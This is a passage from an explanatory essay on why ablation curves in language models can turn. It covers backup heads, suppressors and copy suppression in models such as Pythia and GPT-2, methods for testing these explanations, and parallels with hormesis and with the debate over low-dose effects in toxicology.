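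The 1B model also shows how freezing one group can mislead. Its backup response totaled more than a point and came mostly from a single head, but freezing that head reduced the gain by only 0.10. The suppressors probably weakened instead, because they had less to counteract. The full loss appeared only when the head and the suppressors were both frozen.

In the 410M model, compensation comes mainly from suppressors, which can raise the score by no more than they were lowering it. They lowered the intact model's score by about 1.1 points, and nearly all of that effect had disappeared once ten retrieval heads were removed. At that point, compensation offset about 80% of the loss, so the score was below its starting value. The ablation curve should therefore rise slightly at first and then fall.

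Compensation was much weaker in the larger models. In the 12B model, the suppressors' opposition was only about 0.2 points to begin with, and more than two-thirds of the lost contribution reached the output. A second model family, OPT, showed a similar trend. These results come from one task, and even the 12B model is small by present standards, but they suggest that a turn found in a small model may not appear in a larger one.

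### Was the compensation there all along?

The rival account, from Ahmad and colleagues, is that most apparent compensation was already present as opposition in the intact model, so nothing detects the damage or takes over. On their dose scale, where λ is 1 for an earlier component's normal signal, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for a reversed one, a later component's contribution to the right answer is

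E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on that signal and γ is a fixed slope. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, since its contribution moves opposite to the signal. One with a positive γ is a relay, which passes the signal on. To measure E, they swap the later component's value for the one it has on the partner prompt, under the same weakening of the signal, and record how much the score falls.

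On true statements, one neuron in Gemma-2-9B subtracts 1.06 points from the right answer in the intact model. When the earlier signal is neutral, it subtracts only 0.33, which is its own contribution. When the signal is reversed, it adds 0.40, so its slope is −0.73. Someone who deleted the earlier component without also reversing its signal would see the neuron's contribution rise by 0.73 and might call the change self-repair.

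Deleting a component can't show whether other components respond proportionally or suddenly. In the next table, the same earlier component contributes 2 points and is paired with either a counterweight or a backup that switches on once the signal falls below half.

| Strength of the signal (λ) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier component alone | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
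| With a counterweight (−0.8λ) | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| With a backup that adds 0.8 below λ = 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

Deletion lowers performance by 1.2 points in both cases, although the component contributes 2, so the apparent compensation is 0.8. Only measurements at intermediate strengths can distinguish the two cases. A counterweight that follows the law exactly can't produce a turn as a researcher gradually weakens one component, because adding straight lines gives another straight line. That line may be flatter or slope the other way, but it never changes direction. A turn requires a response that curves or begins only past a threshold.

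#### The evidence for the law

Ahmad and colleagues tested four models (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families) on judging whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. These neurons could influence 81 later directions (neurons or similar units with a fixed output pattern), of which 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This ratio isn't an estimate for whole models, because the team had picked directions whose outputs favour or suppress words related to truth and falsity.

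They fitted each line at λ = 1, 0 and −1, then measured the responses at ½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation at these new points, depending on the model. Because the new points lie between the old ones, this is a fair test of whether the response is smooth but a weak test of whether it is straight. Joining neighbouring measurements with straight lines predicted the new points better than the fitted line did, and a quadratic curve did better still. But the curvature is small, and allowing for it barely changed the slopes.

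The weights alone also partly predicted the size of a slope. Ahmad and colleagues compared the pattern that the earlier neuron writes to the residual stream with the pattern each later direction reads from it. Across the 81 directions, the rank correlation between this match and the size of the slope was 0.73. This supports the idea that the coupling exists before any ablation. But the match predicted a direction's ordinary effect in the intact model about as well, so it may mostly identify influential directions.

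On IOI, name movers 9.6 and 9.9 were gradually shifted towards their values on a prompt with the two names exchanged. This change can reach ten other heads. Seven followed the law, all of them counterweights, and two barely responded. The response of the tenth, negative name mover 11.10, fell and then rose. Head 11.10 gets much of the signal through head 10.7, and when 10.7 was also held fixed, 11.10's response became nearly straight. A bend in one component's response can therefore come from another component that lies between it and the ones being changed.

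The true-or-false experiments cover one task and read the answer at a single position, and the law holds only for λ between 1 and −1. Replacing head 9.6 with its mean went outside this range for 40% of the IOI prompt pairs, compared with 8% for head 9.9. Also, if a component switches on at a different strength for each prompt, the mean response over many prompts may rise steadily even though no single response does. The published fits use averages, so they don't rule this out.

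### Comparing the accounts on the same heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much removing each head hurts performance, with and without the name movers. Several of the heads they removed also appear in the IOI test by Ahmad and colleagues.

| Head | Slope γ (Ahmad and colleagues) | Effect before and after losing the name movers (Vaidyanathan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | −0.886 | −1.25 to +0.27 |
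| 11.2 | −0.127 | −0.36 to +0.24 |
| 10.2 | −0.084 | +0.05 to +0.31 |
| 11.9 | −0.018 | Rises by 0.07 |
| 10.10 | −0.018 | Changes by 0.02 at most |
| 10.6 | −0.012 (not significant) | Rises by 0.10 |
| 10.1 | −0.004 (not significant) | Changes by 0.02 at most |

The two studies used different prompts and removed different sets of name movers, but they found that largely the same heads respond most. Heads 10.7 and 11.2 fit the counterweight account best, because both lowered the correct name's score in the intact model and stopped doing so when the name movers were removed.

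Head 10.2 is harder to classify. It helped slightly before the ablation and more afterwards, so it never opposed the answer overall. It could be described as a backup that does more when needed, or as a head that would contribute 0.31 points if the name movers didn't normally cancel 0.26 of them. Both descriptions fit the same numbers. Whether its response is proportional matters more, and on average it seems to be.

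Heads 10.1, 10.10 and 9.0 (which the swap couldn't reach) are a problem for the original account. They are three of the four backup heads that behave most like name movers, yet they contribute about as much with the name movers in place as without them. Wang and colleagues labeled them backup heads because their direct effect passed a threshold after the name movers were removed, but a head can pass that threshold without having changed. These three look like ordinary contributors that do similar work, and removing them late in a series would do about as much damage as removing them early.

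Suppressors seem to respond to the retrieval heads' signal itself, as a counterweight would, while backups seem to depend on wider changes in the computation. In Pythia, Gupta and colleagues removed the retrieval heads' output only from the direct input to selected later heads, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The suppressors still suppressed less, but the backups hardly responded. This doesn't refute the law, since a slope can include indirect routes, but it makes "the same counterweight doing its usual work" a less complete description of the backups.

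Rushing and Nanda found that the IOI backup heads also copy names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally receive. As a possible explanation for compensation, they speculate that an earlier signal marks the task as unfinished, and that the first capable head to act on this signal also marks the task as done. Ablating that head would leave the task marked as unfinished, so the next capable head would act. They also note that some kinds of head, such as induction heads, don't seem to have replacements.

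### Testing a turn for compensation

The first test is to record every component's direct contribution at each step and fill in the terms of the accounting equation. If compensation caused the turn, the response should increase by more than D exactly where the curve rises. Components earlier than the removed one can't respond, so any change in them means the code is wrong. Direct contributions leave out components that act only through others, so this test is more reliable for finding candidates than for ruling them out.

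Compensating components are hard to find by removing candidates one at a time from the intact network. Gong and colleagues rank heads by how much their ablation effect grows once the name movers are gone. The chance that a documented backup ranked above another head was 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. To test whether any comparable damage would work as well, they removed 16 other sets of three heads, matched to the name movers in depth and in the damage their removal caused. The figure fell to 0.40, slightly worse than chance.

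Next, the researcher repeats the whole ablation curve with the candidates frozen at their intact values until their own turn for removal comes. The repair they carry is

score with the set removed − score with the set removed and the candidates frozen

If the rise disappears when the candidates are frozen, their response produced it. Freezing can itself do harm because it mixes intact and damaged states, so a control should freeze the same number of unresponsive components. Several control sets are needed because the harm varies between sets. Gong and colleagues found that the harm from freezing eight random heads averaged 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.37. Given what happened in Pythia-1B, it is also worth freezing suppressors, backups and normalisation both separately and together.

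Another check is to ablate the candidates along with the original set. If they compensate, the joint loss should exceed the sum of the separate losses, as it did for the name movers and their backups. This test is weak on its own, because suppressors and the heads they depend on can show the same excess. A related test is to remove the circuit and search for another one. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent whether something is alive, reports doing this in four models, where the second search recovered almost none of the behaviour. This rules out a strong, compact backup that the same search could find, but not a response spread over many components, like the 34 heads needed to cover 90% of the positive attention response in Pythia-12B.

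The last test is whether each candidate's contribution changes linearly or switches on abruptly as the researcher weakens the original component. The researcher does this in at least five steps between λ = 1 and 0 and plots each candidate's contribution, for individual prompts as well as on average. Removing whole heads is too coarse for this. Gong and colleagues found a graded response in the backups, but they had only three name movers to remove, which is too few to tell a straight line from a bend.

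| Result | Likely explanation of the turn |
|---|---|
| Freezing removes the rise, and the response bends or switches on | Compensation that outgrows the loss at that step |
| Freezing removes the rise, and the response is a straight line | Counterweights that outweigh the signal they oppose, or components removed in uneven steps |
| Freezing only normalisation removes the rise | A change of scale, often due to zero ablation |
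| The rise remains with all later responses frozen | The removed component was harmful, or the stand-in value favours the right answer |

### Hormesis as overcompensation

One theory of hormesis resembles compensation in networks. Calabrese (2003) argues in *The Maturing of Hormesis as a Credible Dose-Response Model* that hormesis is best understood as a response to both dose and time. A toxic substance first disturbs the organism's internal balance. The organism then slightly overcompensates for the damage, which produces a modest benefit at low doses, and eventually the balance returns. On this theory, the same low dose can look harmful soon after exposure and beneficial later, so researchers who measure only once may miss the benefit or mistake it for the final state.

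Calabrese is a leading advocate of hormesis, and critics have attributed many of the reported low-dose benefits to normal variation. Even if the theory is right for organisms, it can't explain a turn in the ablation curve of a fixed network. Running the damaged network for longer doesn't help it recover, because its weights stay the same. Later layers can add back more than an ablation removed, as in Pythia-1B, but no process then removes the surplus to return the score to its original level.

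A network can adapt only while its weights change, so it must learn to compensate during training. McGrath and colleagues speculate that compensation is a by-product of training, because if training occasionally disrupts a component, networks that tolerate the disruption would do better. Wang and colleagues had suspected dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but this can't be the whole explanation because Chinchilla 7B also compensates and was trained without dropout.

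Retraining after an ablation makes the comparison with hormesis much closer. Engineers often shrink a network by removing some components, training the rest and then removing more. The score then depends on both how much was removed and how much retraining followed, so a researcher should measure it before retraining and at several points afterwards. Extra training can improve even an intact network, so before crediting a gain to adaptation, the researcher should give the intact network the same extra training and compare the two.

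## Checking for opposing processes within the model

If a rise in the curve remains after the researcher freezes every later response, compensation can't explain it. The removed component may already have been pushing the network away from the right answer. More generally, a network may contain processes that each change steadily as the ablation proceeds but push the score in opposite directions, so their sum changes direction. The clearest examples come from toxicology, where experimenters have switched off one process and observed the other alone.

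### How steady processes add up to a turn

Conolly and Lutz (2004), whose work More and colleagues summarise, described four non-monotonic dose responses as superimposed monotonic responses. For example, a hypothetical stimulant at dose d might raise activity by 10d/(1 + d) through one route, which levels off, and lower it by 0.5d through another, which doesn't.

| Dose | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
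|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | 0 | 5 | 6.7 | 8 | 8.9 | 9.4 |
| Depression | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 |
| Sum | 0 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 6 | 4.9 | 1.4 |

Stimulation grows faster than depression below a dose of about 3.5 and more slowly above it, so the sum peaks there.

Opposition alone doesn't produce a turn. If the depression were 4d/(1 + d), it would level off in step with the stimulation, and the sum would be 6d/(1 + d), which never falls. For a network with both helpers and suppressors to have a non-monotonic curve, either the two must respond differently to the same weakening, or the series must remove them at different points.

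Some non-monotonic curves are uncontroversial. Harm plotted against intake of a vitamin is U-shaped, because too little causes deficiency and too much is toxic. Regulators routinely set both a lower and an upper limit for this reason.

### Blocking one process in animals

Blocking one of the suspected processes and repeating the whole dose series is a better test than examining the curve's shape, which can't show that two processes produced it. *The stimulant effects of caffeine on locomotor behaviour in mice* (El Yacoubi, 2000) reports such a test on mice bred without the A2A receptor, one of the receptors that caffeine blocks. In normal mice, caffeine increased movement at 6.25 to 25 milligrams per kilogram and reduced it at 100. In the mice without the receptor, movement declined with dose over the whole range.

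The turn in the curve disappeared, and caffeine slowed the altered mice even at doses that stimulate normal ones. The slowing process is therefore probably active in normal mice at those doses too, but a larger stimulating effect hides it. If the block had merely made the mice unresponsive to caffeine, the turn would also have disappeared, but the curve would have been flat.

*Neuronal adenosine A2A receptors signal ergogenic effects of caffeine* describes a later experiment with a narrower block, in mice that lacked the receptor only in the forebrain. Caffeine at 15 milligrams per kilogram did not stimulate them. This helps locate the stimulating process, but one dose can't show what happened to the rest of the curve.

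The cause of the slowing is less clear. El Yacoubi attributes it to a second receptor, A1, because a drug that blocks A1 also slowed the mice. However, a drug that activates A1 slowed them too, so the explanation can't simply be that less A1 activity means less movement. Another caffeine experiment in mice, cited by More and colleagues, ruled out both receptors as the cause. Blocking a process can therefore give good evidence about that process while leaving the opposing one unidentified.

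Alcohol stimulates at low doses and sedates at high ones. In mice, the enzyme inhibitor cyanamide abolished this reversal, and another inhibitor, 4-methylpyrazole, exaggerated it. These results suggest the reversal depends on how the body breaks alcohol down. But cyanamide inhibits two enzymes, one that can convert alcohol into acetaldehyde and one that converts acetaldehyde into acetate, so we can't tell from this experiment which step matters.

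When experimenters injected alcohol's breakdown products separately into rats' brains, acetate steadily reduced movement, so it could be one of the monotonic processes behind alcohol's curve. Acetaldehyde produced an upside-down U, so it can't be one of those processes. Its curve may itself combine two processes, though, because the body converts acetaldehyde into acetate.

The same substance can also produce similar curves for different reasons. Small doses of alcohol increased both play fighting and social investigation in young animals, but larger doses didn't. Drugs that block opioid receptors prevented the increase in play fighting but not the increase in social investigation. Similarly, a blocking test on one of a language model's tasks is weak evidence about the cause of a similar curve on another.

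Tropane alkaloids slow the heart at low doses and speed it up at high ones. More and colleagues trace their effects to the blocking of muscarinic acetylcholine receptors. Disabling every muscarinic receptor would presumably flatten the entire dose-response curve, which would confirm that the receptors are involved but wouldn't separate the slowing from the speeding up. Separating them requires a block that leaves one of the two effects intact.

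### Copy suppression in GPT-2 small

The negative name movers in the IOI circuit are the best-understood suppressors in a language model. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of them, head 10.7, on ordinary text and found that its main role isn't specific to names. It works in three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
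2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier occurrence of that token.
3. It lowers the token's score, which makes other continuations, such as "war", more likely.

The weights support this account. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose scores it lowers most. McDougall and colleagues then kept only the part of the head's output that lowers the score of an attended token, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. They removed everything else or replaced it with averages. Measured by KL divergence, this changed the model's predictions 76.9% less than replacing the head's whole direct effect with its average. Copy suppression therefore accounts for most of what the head does, though the remaining quarter could still matter on a particular task.

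In IOI, head 10.7 lowers the logit of "Mary" because the name movers promote it and it has already appeared in the sentence. The head suppresses confident copying, and the copied name happens to be correct in every IOI prompt.

If this is correct, weakening the prediction of "Mary" should also weaken the suppression. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiments, removing head 10.7 from the intact model raises the logit difference by 1.25, and removing the other negative name mover, 11.10, raises it by 0.83. When S-inhibition head 8.6 has already been removed, the gains are only 0.62 and 0.41. Head 8.6 helps steer the name movers away from "John", so without it they probably promote "Mary" less, which leaves less for the negative name movers to suppress.

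The effect of removing head 10.7 therefore depends heavily on its position in the ablation series. The rise is largest if a researcher removes it first, about half as large if head 8.6 is already gone, and becomes a fall if all three name movers are already gone.

Head 10.7 also helps compensate for the loss of the name movers, so whether its effect counts as opposition or compensation depends partly on what the researcher removes. Removing the head stops its suppression directly, and removing the name movers stops it by leaving the head nothing to suppress. By McDougall and colleagues' measure, the two negative heads account for 39% of the later heads' response to losing the name movers.

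### Negative contributions without suppressors

A component can lower the right answer's score without being a suppressor in any useful sense. *Through the Looking Glass* divided the logit of each predicted token among single neurons and single attention channels (one dimension of one head's output). Across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token totalled a median of seven times the net support for it, or about eight points in favour and seven against for each net point.

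That seems to imply a huge amount of suppression, so the study tested for components that suppress a particular rival token. It used a hundred pairs of passages per model. The passages in each pair end in the same four tokens but lead the model to confidently predict different next tokens, so the token that wins in one passage loses in the other. The losing token still had positive net support in at least 95% of pairs, and kept 58% to 73% of the support it had in the passage where it won. It lost because the winner had more support, by a median of three to five logits.

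Removing eight of the components that opposed the losing token made it the model's prediction in 8% to 26% of pairs, depending on the model, but the same was true of any other token. The study concludes that most of the opposing contributions are a by-product of moving and reorganising information between layers. About three-quarters of what a layer adds to the residual stream is a fixed linear function of the layer's input, whatever the model is about to predict.

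This contradicts copy suppression less directly than it might seem, because a head in GPT-2 small has 64 channels and removing eight could leave most of a suppressing head in place. The losing tokens also may not be ones that other heads were copying. Still, the result is a good reason not to label every component with a negative contribution a suppressor.

### Why training might produce suppressors

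Wang and colleagues suggest that the negative name movers help the model to hedge. This is plausible because the usual training loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a confident mistake produces a very large loss.

Suppose that copying an earlier token is right 80% of the time, and that the model's copying heads give the copy a probability of 99%, with everything else sharing the remaining 1%. To keep the sum simple, treat "everything else" as a single alternative. The average loss is

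0.8 × −ln(0.99) + 0.2 × −ln(0.01) ≈ 0.93

A suppressor that lowers the copied token's logit by 3.2 reduces that token's probability to 80%. This makes the right answer less likely on four out of five prompts, but the average loss still falls substantially, to 0.50. On a test set where copying is always right, such as IOI, the same suppressor looks purely harmful because it raises the loss from 0.01 to 0.22.

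McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 reduces the model's average loss on ordinary text, mostly through its direct effect on the output. They conclude that the head improves calibration, meaning that the model's confidence better matches how often it is right. The lower loss is good evidence that the head is useful, but it could come from something other than calibration. In one of their examples, the head stops the model from repeating "Adobe" after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe", where the next word is "passwords". If the head mainly suppresses wrong copies, it improves the model's choice of word as well as its confidence. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know how strongly the head acts in different contexts, which McDougall and colleagues say they don't explain.

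One objection is that training could have weakened the copying heads instead of producing a suppressor. McDougall and colleagues say they don't know why models form these heads. Perhaps several heads copy the same token independently, and a later head can correct their combined overconfidence. Dropout isn't a necessary cause, because the researchers also found copy suppression in models trained without it.

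### Running the test on an ablation series

The invented three-component model, with promoter p, backup b and suppressor s, shows what the blocking test should find. The original series removes p, s and b in that order. In each of the other rows, the researcher first removes one component permanently, then removes the other two in the same order.

| Component blocked beforehand | Score at the start, then after each removal | Does the score rise? |
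|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5, 0.5, 2, 0 | Yes |
| Suppressor | 3, 2, 0 | No |
| Backup | 1.5, −1.5, 0 | Yes |
| Promoter | 0.5, 2, 0 | Yes |

Only blocking the suppressor removes the rise. The new curve starts at 3, so it excludes the jump from 1.5 to 3 that the block itself causes. A researcher who plotted that jump as the first step would see a turn and wrongly conclude that the test had failed.

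The test is partly circular here, because the score rose when s was removed, and leaving any such step out of a series also leaves out its rise, whatever the cause. The researcher can learn more by comparing the rise with the effect of removing the same component from the intact network. In the invented model, the score rises by 1.5 in both cases, so the suppressor was lowering it by the same amount from the start. If the two effects differ, the earlier removals have changed what the component does.

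This comparison also shows whether the model has two separate processes. The effects of separate processes add up, so the cross-interaction between them should be close to zero. For the IOI circuit and the 118 heads outside it, the cross-interaction is far from zero. Those heads switch from helping to harming when the circuit is removed, so they aren't a steady opposing process, although the curve they produce looks like one.

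Removing a component tests whether the turn in the curve depends on it at all. Freezing the component at its intact value keeps its opposition constant, which tests whether a change in that opposition produced the turn. Mean ablation wouldn't block the invented suppressor, because its output is constant and already equals its mean.

The researcher should also block several other components that do about as much harm in the intact network as the suspected suppressor. If the turn disappears no matter which component is blocked, the result doesn't single out the suppressor. It also helps to predict the shape of the remaining curve beforehand, as well as whether it will turn. The caffeine result is convincing because the altered mice showed the steady decline expected from the second process alone.

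### Turns when only the strength changes

A strength series avoids the circularity because the component that the researcher blocks isn't one of the steps. Suppose an early component sends a signal to two later ones, a helper and a suppressor. The helper adds 3 to the score as long as the signal is at least half its normal strength, and proportionally less below that. The suppressor subtracts 2 at normal strength and proportionally less as the signal weakens.

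| Signal strength | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both respond | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Suppressor frozen at −2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Helper frozen at 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |

Weakening the signal improves the score at first because the suppressor weakens while the helper is still working fully. Freezing either component removes the turn and leaves a curve that shows only the other process. This is the closest equivalent of the caffeine experiment, with the advantage that the researcher can freeze the suppressor for a single run. The altered mice had lacked the receptor all their lives and may have developed differently as a result.

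A turn may also appear only because the ablation series extends too far. Over the full range that Ahmad and colleagues tested, one counterweight in Qwen2.5-7B went from opposing the verdict by 5.7 points to supporting it by 8.7, summed over true and false statements. But the counterweights level off beyond λ = −1, while the component's direct contribution keeps changing in proportion to λ. If the counterweights together had outweighed the component up to that point, the score would rise until about λ = −1 and then fall, and the turn would mark the end of the network's normal operating range.

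#### Steering

Researchers also increase the strength of a signal. In steering, they add a vector to the model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction, multiplied by a strength α. There is a general reason to expect this to help at first and then do harm. Adding the same vector on every input is equivalent to changing a bias, a constant that many layers add to their output. Training tends to leave such constants where a small change hardly affects the average loss, so the general damage starts near zero and grows roughly with α². The benefit on one narrow task can grow in proportion to α from the start. If the general damage also affects that task, then

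score gained = bα − cα²

where b and c are constants. With b = 2 and c = 0.5, the gain peaks at 2 when α = 2, is back to zero at α = 4 and is −2.5 at α = 5.

This is a sum of two monotonic processes, but the second is only the accumulating damage and needn't correspond to any suppressor in the model. *Through the Looking Glass* describes a similar trade-off in model editing, where any edit has an effect if it is strong enough and does no harm if it is weak enough. A turn in a steering curve is therefore weak evidence of opposing mechanisms unless blocking one of them removes the turn.

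#### Normal use or damage

Extreme settings can reveal what a component is able to do without showing that it ever does so. Korznikov and colleagues took a neuron that responds to hunger in their small story-writing model and set it to −5 times its activation. The model became much less likely to continue with "eat" and more likely to continue with unrelated verbs such as "spin". But neurons in this model can't have negative activations, because a ReLU turns negative values into zero. The experiment therefore confirms that the neuron's output promotes eating, but it isn't evidence that the model uses the neuron to suppress eating.

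Four checks help to tell a mechanism in normal use from damage.

| Check | If the model uses the mechanism on normal inputs | If unnatural activations cause the turn |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the position of the turn with activations on unmodified prompts | The turn lies within their range | The turn lies near the edge or beyond it |
| Look at the candidate in unmodified runs | It opposes the answer more when the signal is stronger | There is no such relationship |
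| Add random vectors of the same length | The score changes much less | The score falls in much the same way |
| Freeze the suspected suppressor | The turn disappears | The turn remains |

The second check is especially useful because it needs no intervention. On ordinary text, McDougall and colleagues selected cases where head 10.7 attended strongly to an earlier token. In 78% of them, that token was among the ten whose scores the head's direct effect lowered most. The head therefore suppresses such tokens even when the model runs normally.

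When a series removes many components, the researcher can also replace them with something closer to their normal output than zeros. *Through the Looking Glass* used a fixed linear function that accounts for most of what each layer adds. The smallest set of components its search found to reproduce a prediction had a median size of 18 when the other components were replaced this way and 16 when they were set to zero, so the zeros weren't the reason the sets were small. If an ablation curve reverses direction with both kinds of replacement, the reversal is less likely to come from damage caused by the zeros.

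### Removals that improve a task

A rise after a removal suggests a suppressor, but if the measure is a single logit, the final normalisation may have caused the rise by enlarging all the logits together. *Through the Looking Glass* compared the right token's logit with its lead over the strongest rival, which a uniform shift can't affect. At the median number of components removed, the two measures differed on whether a removal had helped or hurt in 3% of cases in the study's main model. In some of the other models, they differed in up to 45% of cases. The damage measured by the raw logit sometimes shrank as more components were removed, which would look like a recovery on an ablation curve.

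If the improvement is real, the researcher should measure the loss on ordinary text with and without the component to see whether it does harm everywhere or only on the task. Removing a head like 10.7 improves IOI but makes the model worse in general, which suggests that the head does something useful that happens to hurt on a narrow test. If removal improves both, training may have left something harmful in place. The 13-point gain in arithmetic from removing a few heads of SmolLM3 could be either, because results on other arithmetic problems and three more tasks can't replace a measurement on ordinary text.

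Removing a whole layer is harder to interpret because a layer contains thousands of neurons and several heads. If performance improves, this shows only that their combined effect on the task was harmful. The layer may contain one strong suppressor and many weak helpers, or it may contain no suppressor and produce output that merely interferes with later layers. Restoring its heads and groups of neurons one at a time, and then in pairs, would help distinguish these cases.

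Low-rank parts are easier to test. A researcher can write any weight matrix as a sum

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

in which each part responds to one direction in the input (v) and writes one direction to the output (u), with a strength σ. If deleting some of the parts improves a task, restoring them singly shows which ones do the harm. For each of those, the researcher can check whether u lowers the right answer's score and whether v picks up a signal that supports that answer. A part that does both is a good candidate for a suppressor. If it lowers the score but responds to something unrelated, interference is more likely.

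## Deciding when to accept and act on the finding

A researcher can replicate a turn in an ablation curve and trace it to a likely suppressor without knowing what to do about it. Toxicologists have argued about the same problem with hormesis. Even Axelrod, Burns and colleagues (2004), in *"Hormesis"—an inappropriate extrapolation from the specific to the universal*, accept that some chemicals may be beneficial at low doses. The dispute is about how often this happens, and whether regulators should assume it where nobody has tested for it.

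### Counting hormesis

Edward Calabrese and Linda Baldwin, of the University of Massachusetts, began by collecting examples, and by 2003 they had about 5,000. A collection like this shows that hormesis occurs but not how often, because it leaves out the experiments that found nothing. Calabrese and Baldwin (2001), in *The frequency of U-shaped dose responses in the toxicological literature*, therefore set rules in advance and applied them to almost everything that three journals had published since the 1960s. A dose series qualified only if it had:

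- a control group tested alongside it
- an outcome that could move in either direction from the control
- at least one dose high enough to cause clear inhibition or harm
- at least two doses below the no-observed-adverse-effect level.

A qualifying series counted as hormetic if it passed any one of three tests. Two required at least one low dose to differ from the control in the direction opposite to harm, either by a statistically significant amount or with error ranges that didn't overlap. The third required at least three low doses to differ from the control by 10% or more in that direction, whether or not the differences were significant.

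| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Articles screened | 20,285 |
| Articles with a qualifying dose series | 195 (1%) |
| Qualifying dose series | 668 |
| Series counted as hormetic | 245 (37%) |

On this view, hormesis seems rare only because so few experiments test enough low doses to detect it.

Under the threshold model, doses below the threshold do nothing, so their results should fall above and below the control about equally often. Calabrese reports that among nearly 1,800 such doses in the same data, results above the control outnumbered the rest by 2.5 to 1, and the average result was 115% of the control.

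Two drug-screening databases later gave similar results, according to *Hormesis: principles and applications* (Calabrese, 2015). The US National Cancer Institute had tested nearly 2,200 chemicals on 13 strains of yeast, at five concentrations each. Between 50% and 60% of the yeast series met the entry criteria, depending on the strain, and about 70% of those showed evidence of hormesis. Results above the control again outnumbered the rest by nearly 2.5 to 1. A screen of nearly 2,000 antibiotics on *E. coli* also contradicted the threshold model.

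Calabrese concludes that hormesis should be the model regulators use by default when the data are too limited to show a curve's shape. He argues that nobody can check the linear model at the doses that matter. In the largest rodent study of a carcinogen, 24,000 mice were enough to measure a risk of one in a hundred, but regulators often work with risks near one in a million. He also argues that if regulators demanded proof of hormesis for each chemical, they would almost never apply it, because establishing a modest effect at low doses requires testing many doses and repeating the experiments.

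### What the critics made of the counts

Mushak (2009), in *Ad hoc and Fast Forward*, objected that Calabrese's group searched existing databases instead of designing experiments to test for hormesis. He also cut the 37% to 11% by counting only the 74 of 668 series that had passed a significance test. Calabrese (2009), in *Hormesis: A Conversation with a Critic*, replied that only 213 of the 668 had been eligible for that test, so the right figure was 74 out of 213, or 34.7%. Calabrese is right about this, because the other 455 series were never tested.

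Thayer, Melnick and colleagues (2005), in *Fundamental Flaws of Hormesis for Public Health Decisions*, criticise the 10% rule. If 20 of 100 control animals have tumours and 18 of 100 treated animals do, this counts as a 10% fall under the rule, but a fall at least that large would occur by chance more than a third of the time. Because all the doses share one control group, an unusual control group could also produce all three required differences at once. Calabrese answers that this rule was stricter than the others in practice, and that leaving it out hardly changes the overall percentage.

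He is less convincing on multiple testing. He argues that the usual corrections don't apply because the data come from very different experiments, but each series still had several chances to pass. With an average of 2.7 low doses per series and a 2.5% chance of a false positive in the hormetic direction at each, about 7% of series would pass the significance test by luck. This is well short of 34.7%, so a correction would reduce the count but not eliminate it.

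Calabrese and Baldwin's check on individual doses supports the same conclusion. Of 1,089 low doses, 213 differed from the control in the hormetic direction and 7 in the harmful one. If none had any effect, an ordinary significance test would flag about 27 in each direction by chance.

A systematic error is harder to exclude. According to Mushak's summary, the statistician Kenny Crump reanalysed the yeast data and argued that the handling of the controls could have created the effect. If measurements vary by 10% around their true value and the control is measured about 6% too low, results above the control will outnumber those below by roughly 2.5 to 1, even if no chemical has any effect. Testing more chemicals wouldn't help if they all had the same faulty baseline.

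In Crump's reanalysis, which had eight times as much variability as the original, the evidence for hormesis was no longer significant. Calabrese rejects the reanalysis because the original investigators confirmed in writing that they hadn't analysed their data in Crump's way. That is good evidence about their method, but it doesn't rule out a consistent difference between control and treated samples. The original data are lost, so nobody can check whether there was one.

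The 37% also applies to an unusual 1% of articles. Scientists may test several low doses because they already expect an effect there. In a separate set of 409 growth curves from the US National Toxicology Program, Calabrese's group found evidence of hormesis in 128 (31%), but rated the evidence "low" in 98 of them. Only 7% of the curves had stronger evidence, though these studies weren't designed to look for effects at low doses.

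Hormesis is therefore probably not rare in experiments that can detect it, but 37% isn't the probability that an untested chemical is hormetic. Even if it were, a regulator who assumed hormesis for every chemical would be wrong about most of them. Calabrese would reply that many of the other 63% might have shown hormesis if the experimenters had measured at more than one time. That is possible, but it is too weak a reason to assume hormesis by default.

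### From a common effect to a safe assumption

Even with an accurate count, regulators wouldn't know what to do, because a low dose can help in one way and harm in another. Proponents have cited cadmium as a model hormetic agent, partly because rats given low doses had fewer testicular tumours, though the difference wasn't significant. Thayer and colleagues point out that in the same study and dose range, abnormal growths in the prostate became significantly more common.

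The dioxin TCDD is an example of how adding up outcomes can create hormesis. As the dose rose, some tumours became more common and others less common. No individual curve changed direction, but the total number of tumours followed a hormetic curve. Averaging over unlike prompts can mislead an ablation researcher in the same way.

People also differ in exposure and sensitivity. Relative to their weight, children drink up to seven times as much water as adults, so a limit that puts adults in the beneficial range may put children above that range. Moderate alcohol use may benefit some adults, but doctors advise pregnant women not to drink alcohol at all. Axelrod and colleagues argue that proposals to include low-dose benefits in risk assessment generally ignore what is known about exposure and susceptibility.

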